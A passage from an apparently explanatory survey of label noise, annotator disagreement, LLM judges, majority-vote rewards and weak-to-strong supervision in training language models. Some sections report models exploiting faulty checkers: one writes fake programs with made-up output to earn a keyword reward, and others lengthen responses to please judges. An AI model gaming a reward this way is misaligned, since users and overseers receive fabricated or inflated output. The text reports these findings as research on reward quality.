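The researchers read samples of these pairs to find out why. Length was the most common reason, contributing to 38% of disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting and ambiguous requests were also common. Mistakes in the responses contributed to 14% and 24% of disputes, respectively. Most of these disputes therefore look like differences of taste or interpretation, though the sample was small.

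Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could identify which pairs of responses had divided people. They treated a small gap between the two rewards as a sign of disagreement and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every ordinary reward model scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance. Training on all the annotations instead of majority votes did not help. It lowered the MultiPref model's average probability for the preferred response from 0.79 to 0.67 even when people agreed. This fits the earlier finding that models trained on soft labels are poor at predicting which cases will be contentious.

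A single reward doesn't show whether annotators disagree. If two responses get equal scores, the annotators may not care which they get, or half may strongly want one and half the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models to predict a mean and a variance for each response. These models picked the preferred response as accurately as ordinary reward models, and scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 at detecting disputes. A model that predicted the full distribution of ratings from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. That is better than chance, but a developer who relied on such a detector would still miss many disputes.

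More recent results are similar. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared the scores of many models with human ratings of 500 pairs of responses. For one large reward model, the correlation fell from 0.25 on all the pairs to 0.11 on the 325 that people disagreed about most. Some decline is inevitable, because an average of conflicting ratings is less stable.

Few public datasets allow this kind of check. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowdworkers with screened experts on MultiPref, where each group annotated every pair twice, and reports large disagreement between the groups on individual items. The study could not use two other well-known datasets because one had no items rated by more than one person and the public version of the other, HelpSteer2, contained only combined scores.

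### When language models do the judging

Developers can also turn expertise into a reward with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) takes the criteria that physicians wrote for one type of task in HealthBench and condenses them into 29 reusable ones, such as not inventing laboratory results. During training, a language model acting as the *judge* checks each response against the relevant criteria, and the average of its verdicts becomes the reward. The physicians' expertise affects the reward only through the wording of the criteria, because the judge does all the scoring.

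The choice of judge matters a good deal. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical questions, keeping the rubrics fixed and changing only the judge. The untrained model scored 0.257 on the English part of HealthBench. After training, it scored between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on which of five judges was used. The difference between the highest and lowest trained scores was larger than the gain from training with the worst judge.

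The researchers then combined two judges, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and DeepSeek-V3.1. Averaging their ratings produced a model that scored 0.307, between the scores of the models trained with each judge alone. The score rose to 0.347 when the researchers removed the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most.

The removal works through GRPO's comparison of each response with its group. The program divides the gap between the two judges' ratings by the width of the scale. If the result is above 0.30, it replaces the response's reward with the average reward of the undisputed responses to the same question. The response is then exactly average, so its advantage is zero and it contributes nothing to the gradient. Here is how that works for four responses rated from 1 to 5:

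| Response | Judges' ratings | Average | Advantage with averaging | Reward after removal | Advantage after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 and 5 | 5 | +1.51 | 5 | +1.41 |
| B | 4 and 4 | 4 | +0.30 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 3 and 3 | 3 | −0.90 | 3 | −1.41 |
| D | 5 and 1 | 3 | −0.90 | 4 | 0 |

One judge considered D excellent and the other considered it very poor, but averaging treats it exactly like C, which both considered mediocre. After the replacement, D neither encourages nor discourages anything. The other three responses still train the model, so the question stays in use.

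The improvement from 0.307 to 0.347 is large, but there are reasons for caution. The grader for these scores was GPT-4o-mini, a language model. When Liu and colleagues had a model from another company grade the same responses, the version with disputed responses removed fell behind the one trained with DeepSeek alone:

| Source of the reward | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
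| Gemini alone | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| DeepSeek alone | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| Both, disputed responses removed | 0.347 | 0.322 |

The method was also very sensitive to the threshold. On a subset of 1,000 HealthBench questions, removing 5% of responses raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but removing 2% lowered it to 0.273 and removing 14% lowered it to 0.251. These jumps suggest that chance differences between training runs may explain part of the result. A more elaborate version did perform well under both graders, scoring 0.364 with the original and 0.355 with the other. It paired DeepSeek with GPT-4o-mini, gave more weight to whichever judge was more certain, and removed disputed responses.

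Training also made the responses much longer. They averaged 1,610 characters before training and between 3,016 and 4,742 after training with a single judge, depending on the judge. A good score didn't require the extra text. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty cut the average from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the score on the 1,000-question subset rose from 0.296 to 0.314. Liu and colleagues had set the weight of the penalty for diverging from the starting model to zero, so nothing in the objective discouraged the model from changing its style to suit the judge.

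These judges are language models, and they disagree in a different way than physicians do. In four related runs, the program removed about a quarter of all responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of the removed responses. GPT-4o-mini was more lenient overall, whereas differences in overall strictness explained very little of the variation among HealthBench's physicians. In one case, the rubric required the response to state that doctors should not override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, but the response argued that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated this response 4.99 out of 5, and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. By the rubric, DeepSeek was right, so removing the response also discarded a correct low rating.

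A judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. In *RAR²*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) had one judge apply each criterion to the same response several times. They dropped a criterion for a question if the verdicts varied too much to separate good responses from bad ones. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 46.2% to 49.7%. During training on HealthBench, the judge's verdicts were unstable for more than 40% of the criteria. Removing the randomness from the judge's output made its verdicts steadier, but its agreement with human experts was over 15% lower than when it reasoned at length. A judge can therefore repeat the same mistake every time, and filtering for consistency would leave that mistake in the reward.

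### What each way of combining judgments loses

Averaging experts' judgments includes every judgment but hides which ones produced the result. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a correct point scores +1, a missing point 0 and a false claim −1. A response with two correct points and one false claim averages one third, and so does a response with one correct point and two omissions. The false claim might harm a patient, but the reward doesn't show which response contains it.

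Dropping disputed cases protects the reward from unreliable judgments, but the model can't learn from the cases that are dropped. This is already common practice. The public version of HelpSteer2, for example, leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement. A developer who did the same with HealthBench would lose more than a fifth of the cases. The losses would be heaviest among conversations that lack context, where a chatbot most needs to learn to ask for more information.

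Dropping disputed cases also removes minority views, even though no vote is taken. If four doctors in ten would keep a certain kind of patient at home, the training data would contain only patients on whom all ten agree. The chatbot will still encounter the disputed patients in use, and will then rely on the behavior it had before this training and on whatever it learned from easier cases. Liu and colleagues warn that the filter may also discard cases in which only one judge has noticed a safety problem.

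Filtering criteria by agreement also has drawbacks. Zhu and colleagues had three language models write criteria for each medical question and kept only those that all three supported. The trained model scored 32.7% on the hard part of HealthBench, compared with 23.6% to 26.0% when a single model wrote the criteria. But its score on a test of following instructions fell from 87% before training to 45%, while the versions trained on a single model's criteria stayed above 80%. The full method, which also penalised false claims and compared tied responses directly, raised that score to 75%. The researchers trained each version only once, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

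Keeping a separate reward for each group or criterion preserves the disagreement for longest. Siththaranjan and colleagues show what pooling can destroy, using a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

| Training data | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Accuracy at picking the more helpful response |
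|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness choices | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model preferred the harmful answer nearly seven times as often as the harmlessness model did. With two separate rewards, a developer could require a response to do well on both. That requires a record of which criterion each annotator used, and annotators who read the same instructions differently may not know which one they applied. Training separate reward models also leaves less data for each.

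The researchers' alternative doesn't need such a record. Their reward model learns a distribution of scores for each response from the pooled data. The developer then optimises a very low point in that distribution instead of its average. For one version of the model, this cut the jailbreak figure from 32.1% to 13.4% with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

Separate rewards only postpone the choice, because the chatbot still has to send the patient one reply. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) lists several proposals for making that choice, including personalised models and MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of whichever group the policy serves worst. Personalisation suits questions of taste, such as how long a reply should be, but two patients with the same symptoms should not get different facts. Maximising the lowest reward protects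 a minority that would be outweighed in an average, but it also lets a group that is mistaken about the facts block a reply that would have helped everyone.

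## When do wrong labels cancel out, and when do they steer the model?

Suppose a clinic's records state whether each of 10,000 patients had pneumonia, and a software fault has reversed 20% of the entries at random. A model trained on these records can still learn to recognise pneumonia. Now suppose the software works but the clinic's doctors write "no pneumonia" for every patient without a fever, which also makes 20% of the entries wrong. A model trained on those records will probably learn the doctors' habit.

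### Random flips

Code yes as 1 and no as 0, and let e be the probability that a label flips. A case with the true label y then has an expected label of

(1 − e) × y + e × (1 − y) = e + (1 − 2e) × y

With e at 20%, the expected label is 0.8 for a true yes and 0.2 for a true no. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.6, but a true yes still has the higher expected label. At 50% the gap disappears, and above 50% it reverses.

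The theory of such noise dates from 1988, and *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) sets out its main results. If a share e of the labels is flipped, a model that is wrong on a share R of cases disagrees with the noisy labels on e + (1 − 2e) × R of them. With 20% flips, a model with a true error rate of 5% disagrees with 23% of the labels, and one with a true error rate of 10% disagrees with 26%. The more accurate model still disagrees with fewer labels, so with enough data a developer can find the best model without any clean labels. The number of examples that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)². Compared with clean labels, that is about 2.8 times as many examples for 20% flips and 25 times as many for 40%.

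Rewards behave the same way. Suppose one of four responses is right, so the correct rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the group's average gives advantages of 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If each reward flips with a probability of 20%, the expected rewards are 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the expected advantages are 0.45, −0.15, −0.15 and −0.15. Each is exactly 0.6 times its former value. Wilson and colleagues prove that this holds for any batch: independent flips multiply the expected update by 1 − 2e and leave its direction alone. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds a further factor.)

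False alarms and misses can occur at different rates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, gives the general scaling factor for the signal as 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. The radiologists who flagged 10% of clear scans and missed 30% of tumours would therefore shrink the signal to 0.6 of its size, as randomly flipping 20% of labels does.

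Experts make more mistakes on hard cases than on easy ones. Diochnos covers this with Massart noise, where each case has its own flip rate, always below one half. A perfect model still disagrees with the fewest labels, but an imperfect model can now disagree with fewer labels than another that makes fewer mistakes. Suppose model A is wrong on 10% of cases, all borderline ones with a flip rate of 45%, while model B is wrong on 5%, all clear ones with a flip rate of 5%. A's mistakes raise its disagreement with the labels by 10% × (1 − 0.9), or 1 percentage point. B's raise it by 5% × (1 − 0.1), or 4.5 points, so B looks worse even though it makes half as many mistakes.

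Wrong labels do the most damage per label when they are concentrated in certain kinds of case. In an example from Diochnos, an adversary reverses slightly more than half of the labels for some kinds of case. If those kinds make up 10% of the data, the adversary has to reverse only a little over 5% of all labels. A model that can give only one answer to each kind of case, and that follows the majority of the labels, gets the whole 10% wrong. Collecting more data with the same pattern of errors does not help.

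### How a model memorises flipped labels

These guarantees assume that the model picks the best of a limited set of rules. A large network can instead fit every label in the key, including the wrong ones. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) summarise the early experiments in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. Deep networks could fit training sets with randomly assigned labels. When only some labels were wrong, networks usually learned the consistent patterns first and the wrong labels later.

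The gradient p − y explains both stages. Suppose 100 similar patients all have pneumonia, but 20 have a flipped label. Early in training, the 80 correct labels outweigh the 20 wrong ones, and the model's probability of pneumonia rises for the whole group. When it reaches 80%, each correct label has a gradient of 0.2 in one direction and each wrong label has a gradient of 0.8 in the other, so each side totals 16 and they cancel. Moving all 100 predictions together can no longer lower the loss, so the model can lower it only by treating the 20 patients as exceptions. A large network can find something to identify them by, such as a smudge on each scan. If training goes through the same records hundreds of times, the same labels are wrong each time, so the errors don't average out.

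Baygorrea and Gomes measured this with small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits from partly corrupted labels. As the networks memorised more of the wrong labels, their predictions on the training images contained more information about the label errors. The networks had memorised errors for particular images, and this did not carry over to new ones. When the researchers drew wrong labels for new images, the networks' predictions contained almost no information about those labels.

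With ten digits, the true digit remains the most common label until 90% of the labels are wrong, provided that the errors are spread evenly over the other nine. Baygorrea and Gomes also tried replacing every label with a wrong one. Accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. A network trained on sevens labelled as every digit except seven learns not to predict "seven" for them, so its predictions still carry information about the true digit.

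Stopping training early helps when a network learns the correct labels before the wrong ones, but networks do not always learn in that order. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that models trained on arithmetic tasks fitted the wrong labels first when every update used the entire training set, and larger models did so faster. The study's explanation is that a wrongly labelled example can produce a larger gradient than a correctly labelled one. Another remedy is to adjust only a small set of the model's parameters. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a finding that such methods generally withstand 20% to 60% label noise better than full fine-tuning, presumably because they leave less room for memorising.

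### How errors add up

A model that sees each example only once or twice has little chance to memorise it. The labels in a batch instead shape the model through their combined effect, since the training program adds up their gradients before changing the parameters.

Gradients are vectors, so the length of their sum depends on their directions. The squared length of the sum equals the sum of the squared lengths plus a term for each pair of vectors, which is positive if the two point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite ones. If the vectors are unrelated, these pair terms average out to zero, so the sum of 51 vectors of length 1 typically has a length of about √51, or 7, compared with 51 if they all point the same way.

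A batch of 256 examples with 20% of its labels wrong has about 51 errors. If each error has length 1, and each example also contributes 0.15 in a shared direction that improves the model, the shared parts add up to 0.15 × 256, or about 38. Unrelated errors mostly cancel, leaving a total length of about 7, which barely deflects the update. Errors that all point the same way add up to about 51, which outweighs the shared part and reverses the update if they point against it.

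| Examples in batch | Shared signal | 20% wrong, errors unrelated | 20% wrong, errors aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 64 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 12.8 |
| 256 | 38 | 7 | 51 |
| 1,024 | 154 | 14 | 205 |

Larger batches make unrelated errors less important, because the signal grows with the number of examples and those errors grow only with the square root of that number. Larger batches don't help with aligned errors, which grow as fast as the signal and are a third larger than it in every row.

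### Majority votes compared with correct answers

Wilson and colleagues measured these quantities in language models to learn why models often improve at mathematics under a *majority-vote reward*. This reward gives credit to responses that match the model's most common answer. When that answer is wrong, the reward encourages a mistake, so it is unclear where better answers could come from.

They split the majority-vote update into two parts. One part lies along the update that correct answers would have produced from the same responses:

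majority-vote update = (1 − β) × correct-answer update + remainder

The remainder is at right angles to the correct-answer update. The number β measures *shrinkage*, which in plain gradient descent only shortens the step. The remainder's length, as a fraction of the correct-answer update's length, measures *misdirection*. For Qwen3-4B-Base before training, β was about −0.06, so the step was slightly longer than it should have been, and misdirection was 0.43. The angle between the two updates was therefore about 22 degrees.

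Part of that angle comes from which questions happened to be in the batch. Even two updates from correct answers point in somewhat different directions if they come from different questions. The researchers therefore split the questions into halves and compared updates across the halves using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. They used these comparisons to estimate what the cosine between the two kinds of update would be with unlimited questions. This corrected cosine can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.

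| Model | Correct vs correct, different questions | Majority vote vs correct, different questions | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

In all five models, the majority-vote update agreed with a correct-answer update almost as well as two correct-answer updates agreed with each other.

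The wrong votes did little harm because their errors were nearly unrelated. In Qwen3-4B-Base, gradients from correct answers had an average cosine of 0.022 with one another on questions where the majority was right, which corresponds to the shared 0.15 in the example above. The errors had an average cosine below 0.001, about the same as with a purely random reward. A wrong vote also has little effect on the model's output on its own question. In batches of 64 or 128 questions, the question's own gradient caused less than 1% of that change. In the first training batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, and the update still made correct responses more likely on an estimated 82% of them.

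The researchers left out questions on which the responses were all right or all wrong, because training on the correct answers produces no update there. This choice favours majority voting, which still rewards some responses when they are all wrong but differ. Adding these questions for Qwen3-4B-Base hardly changed the corrected cosine (0.985), but raised misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75. So the errors still cancel, but only in a larger batch.

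To separate the effect of the number of errors from that of their pattern, Wilson and colleagues made two corrupted versions of the correct rewards for the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base responses. In one they flipped rewards at random, and in the other they marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest wrong responses as correct.

| Rewards flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, flips by length |
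|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The estimate for 31% random flips is less certain than the others, but the contrast with flips by length is clear. Each flip by length trained the model to write less, whatever the question. With 31% of labels flipped this way, the update pointed slightly away from the one that correct answers would have produced.

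Milder preferences did far less damage than the length rule. Rewarding whichever answer a randomly chosen response gave, which favours common answers on every question, produced a corrected cosine of 0.96, and an off-the-shelf reward model produced 0.98. Both were measurably below 1.

Updating the model in the right direction at each step did not guarantee the same final result as training on correct answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions in the same order, once with correct answers and once with majority votes. At step 20, misdirection in the majority-vote run had fallen to 0.24. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the accuracy of single answers rose by 23.7 percentage points with majority votes and 26.2 with correct answers. But when the researchers drew 64 answers to each problem and scored the most common one, accuracy rose from 0.747 to only 0.772 with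 majority votes, compared with 0.845 with correct answers. Majority-vote training mostly made the model give its usual answer more consistently.

Training also corrected some of the model's usual answers. Of 66 very hard problems where the model's majority answer had been wrong, it got 13 right after training, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. The model had not trained on those problems, so the improvement must have come from what it learned on others.

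The researchers do not fully explain the remaining gap, which doubling the batch did not close. One clue is that errors from different training steps had a small shared component, with an average cosine of 0.03 compared with 0.001 for random rewards, and they built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Old votes also did worse than fresh ones. When the researchers scored the step-20 responses against the untrained model's majority answers, the labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but the update contained 63% of the correct-answer update instead of 98%.

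The study covers only mathematics and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Both training runs used the same model from the Qwen family, which is known to improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. The runs lasted 26 steps, too few to show whether training on a model's own votes eventually collapses.

### Wrong rewards that a model can trigger

A model can exploit the length rule by writing shorter responses, but it can't cause or avoid a random flip. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters. They trained small models to add and subtract long decimals, using a checker whose mistakes they controlled. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Moderate random mistakes slowed the improvement but barely changed the final accuracy.

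Another experiment used a checker that accepted any response containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", one model levelled off at 64% correct, compared with 86% for the same model under a perfect checker. When the word was "python", its accuracy fell to 0.6%, because it wrote something that looked like a program and then made up the output, whereas it could start with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic properly. In further tests, the outcome depended on how common the rewarded phrase was at the start of training and on whether responses containing it tended to be right.

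Another faulty checker accepted any answer close enough to the correct value. Training stalled because almost every answer soon earned the reward. The researchers then halved the range, so that the checker accepted near misses only above the correct value, or only below it. The models ended up worse, even though the checker now accepted fewer wrong answers. This is probably because rewarding errors on only one side teaches a model to overestimate or underestimate, while rewarding errors on both sides favors neither.

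Wrongly rejecting correct answers did less harm than wrongly accepting incorrect ones, even in an extreme case. A checker that rejected every response in English led one model to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved as usual. The damage from wrongly accepted answers was also hard to repair. A perfect checker used at every tenth step rescued the runs that had levelled off, but the "python" run still collapsed unless the perfect checker was used at every second step.

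Random errors can do more harm than the formula suggests. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards on 40% of questions flipped, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that rate. In another study, flipping 10% of the rewards for individual responses lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

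*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that randomly flipped labels are a poor substitute for real mistakes, which tend to be systematic and ambiguous. It also shows that an experiment can overstate a model's tolerance for wrong labels when some of those labels are actually correct. The study built a deliberately false answer key from answers that had been marked wrong, but 16.4% of them were correct. With those removed, a model trained on the false answers scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers.

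### Errors that experts share

A careless doctor's mistakes do little harm to a large training set if they follow no pattern. Condorcet's jury theorem relies on several votes on the same question to cancel errors, but in training, errors can also cancel across questions because every label changes the same parameters. One label per case may therefore be enough. Mistakes that many doctors learned from the same teacher or textbook do not cancel this way.

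Guidelines have the same effect. If a guideline sets the threshold for treatment too high, every doctor who follows it will mislabel patients just below the threshold in the same direction. Similarly, a diagnosis that is fashionable for ten years will be too common in the records from those years, whichever doctors wrote them.

The earlier studies of discussion offer some evidence of such one-sided errors, because most changes to the majority labels went in one direction, for both the retina photographs and the grant descriptions. Random slips would be unlikely to produce this pattern. A model trained on the original majority grades would have learned to underrate eye disease, and training it on more photographs labelled the same way would have made it do so more consistently.

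A model can learn a shared error as a rule only if its input shows which cases are affected. Suppose doctors miss more pneumonia at weekends because they are tired. If the records include the date, the model can learn to predict a lower risk of pneumonia at weekends. If they don't, it cannot learn this rule, but the missed cases still lower its risk estimates for all similar patients.

Replacing human experts with AI judges does not eliminate shared errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together carried only about as much information as two independent judges.

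### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A model that already knows a good deal about a subject may not copy all of its supervisor's errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by having a small model stand in for fallible human experts. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the share of the gap that the student closes:

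share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. A student that imitated the supervisor perfectly would recover none of it.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, a model from the GPT-4 family with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. When the task was to predict which chatbot responses people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to train a reward model on the choices of imperfect judges.

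Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model has already learned much of what it needs from its original training text, so the weak supervisor's labels only have to indicate which task to do. Supervisor mistakes that fit nothing the student has learned are harder for it to reproduce than correct answers. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even though the training rewarded agreement.

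With unlimited data, the student would eventually copy everything. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, there were signs of this within a single pass through the data, as its true accuracy often rose and then fell. Using correct labels to choose the best stopping point raised the share recovered on language tasks by 15 percentage points, but a developer with only weak labels cannot do that. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the supervisor needs to be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student should not train on its labels for too long.

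Burns and colleagues also added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made small students slightly worse. The method relies on the student being right when it disagrees with the supervisor, which is doubtful if it has learned the supervisor's misconceptions.

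Later work gets better results by discarding doubtful labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to read the supervisor's internal activations and predict whether each of its labels was correct. They kept only the labels with the highest predicted accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of four students:

| Task and models (supervisor → student) | Unfiltered weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
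|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-0.6B → 14B | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B → 8B | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-0.6B → 14B | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-1B → 13B | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Filtering helped in all four cases. In three of them, it matched or nearly matched training on correct labels, including in mathematics, where the supervisor was right on only about 4% of the test problems. In the fourth, the OLMo2 chess student stayed 13 points short of that level.

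The Qwen chess student learned more from filtered labels than from the official puzzle answers, partly because those answers were imperfect. When the filter kept a move that the answer key marked as wrong, the chess program Stockfish often rated it above the official one. Replacing those moves with the official ones lowered accuracy only from 44.1% to 43.6%, so most of the gain came from which puzzles the filter selected. The filter favoured easier puzzles, and the gradients of the selected examples pointed in more similar directions. Using each trained student to supervise the next, larger one raised the final score to 48.2%.

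The filter needs some correct labels to learn from. These can come from a different dataset, such as easier mathematics problems, but the filter worked less well on a different type of task. It also depends on the supervisor's internal activations, which nobody can read from a human expert. The researchers leave noisy human labels to future work.

All of these supervisors were language models, and people may make different mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that a strong model may imitate human errors more easily than a small model's errors, because it has learned a lot about human behavior. For example, the pretraining data of a model trained on doctors' labels probably includes the textbooks from which the doctors learned their mistakes.

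## Can the right answer be recovered from disagreement alone?

Filtering a weak supervisor's labels required some correct labels, but a developer may have only the answers that several experts gave to the same few thousand questions. An expert who usually agrees with the others is probably more accurate than one who rarely does, so the developer could use the pattern of agreement to weight the experts' answers. Whether this recovers the right answers depends on why the experts agree.

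### The Dawid–Skene method

A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard method in 1979. It runs in a loop:

1. Guess the right answer to each question, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and work out each expert's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the more accurate experts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

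From the second round on, the guesses are probabilities, so an expert whose answer has an 80% probability of being correct gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer.

Suppose experts A, B and C answer yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer to half of them is yes. The experts are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time and err independently, but the developer knows none of this. On 100 typical questions, all three agree on 51. A is outvoted on 11, B on 15 and C on 23. The majority therefore matches A on 89 questions, B on 85 and C on 77, which gives the developer a first estimate of each expert's accuracy.

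Votes change the odds of an answer as in the earlier example of ten experts, except that each vote now counts according to that expert's own estimated accuracy. When B and C outvote A, the odds that A is right are

(0.89 / 0.11) × (0.15 / 0.85) × (0.23 / 0.77) ≈ 0.43

which is a probability of 30%. Doing this for every pattern of votes gives new estimates of accuracy, and further rounds bring them closer to the true figures:

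| Stage | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the majority | 89.0% | 85.0% | 77.0% |
| After one round | 87.8% | 82.4% | 72.4% |
| After three rounds | 88.1% | 81.4% | 70.6% |
| Final value | 90.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% |

With the final values, A has a 49% chance of being right when B and C disagree with A. If B were only as good as C, that chance would be 62%, and the method would choose A's answer over the majority's. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that no other way of combining yes-or-no votes does better on average, provided the experts err independently and their accuracies are known.

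For questions with more than two answers, the method estimates a table for each expert that shows, for example, how often the expert says "mild" when the truth is "severe". These tables need a lot of data because a five-point scale has 25 entries per expert, and a few hundred cases leave many entries with only a handful of observations. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) reduces the table to one number for how sharply a judge's ratings rise with quality, plus four thresholds for how the judge uses the scale. On three benchmarks rated by AI judges, this version correlated better with human ratings than the other ways of combining scores that Ahn tested, including Dawid–Skene.

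### Two explanations of the same votes

The accuracies can also be worked out directly from how often each pair of experts agrees. Let an expert's *edge* be twice their accuracy minus 1, so that guessing has an edge of 0. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

2 × agreement − 1 = edge of the first × edge of the second

| Pair | Agreement | Product of edges |
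|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.32 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives A's edge squared: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so A's edge is 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, the accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. If it is −0.8, they are 10%, 20% and 30%, and the right answer to every question is the opposite of what the first solution implies. Both solutions predict the same votes, so collecting more votes cannot show which is true.

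The developer has to choose by assuming that the experts are better than chance. Starting from the majority vote makes that choice implicitly, as does Ahn's model, which requires every judge's ratings to rise with quality. The assumption is usually safe, but it can fail on questions chosen for being difficult or misleading.

Independence is a stronger assumption. It means that, among questions with the same right answer, one expert's mistake does not make another's more likely. The equation for agreement does not hold without it. Even with independence, two experts would not be enough, since 74% agreement fits accuracies of 90% and 80% as well as 100% and 74%.

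The method also assumes that each case has one right answer. Xu and Jurgens point out that such models attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators rather than ambiguous cases. If four doctors in ten keep patients at home because they weigh the harms differently, the method will rate them as less accurate than the other six.

### How a shared mistake looks like skill

Now suppose A is still right 90% of the time, but B and C learned the same rule from a textbook, and the rule is wrong on 30% of questions. Each of them follows it 95% of the time and gives the opposite answer otherwise, with independent slips. B and C are then right on 68% of questions. They agree with each other on 90.5% of questions and with A on only 64.4%. The same calculation gives:

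| Expert | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 66% |
| B | 68% | 95% |
| C | 68% | 95% |

The method's accuracy estimates measure how often each expert agrees with the textbook rather than with the truth. B and C match the textbook 95% of the time, and A matches it 66% of the time. Three independent experts with these estimated accuracies would produce exactly the same pattern of votes, so checking how well the model fits the data would not reveal the error. When B and C outvote A, the method gives their answer a probability of 99.5%, but that answer is right only about one time in five. Overall, the final labels are right 72% of the time, and the developer would have done much better to use A's answers alone.

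AI judges share mistakes often enough that the method fails in practice. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' majority was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, while the best single judge scored 71.8%. If the judges had kept their individual error rates but erred independently, their majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

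Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the formula is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

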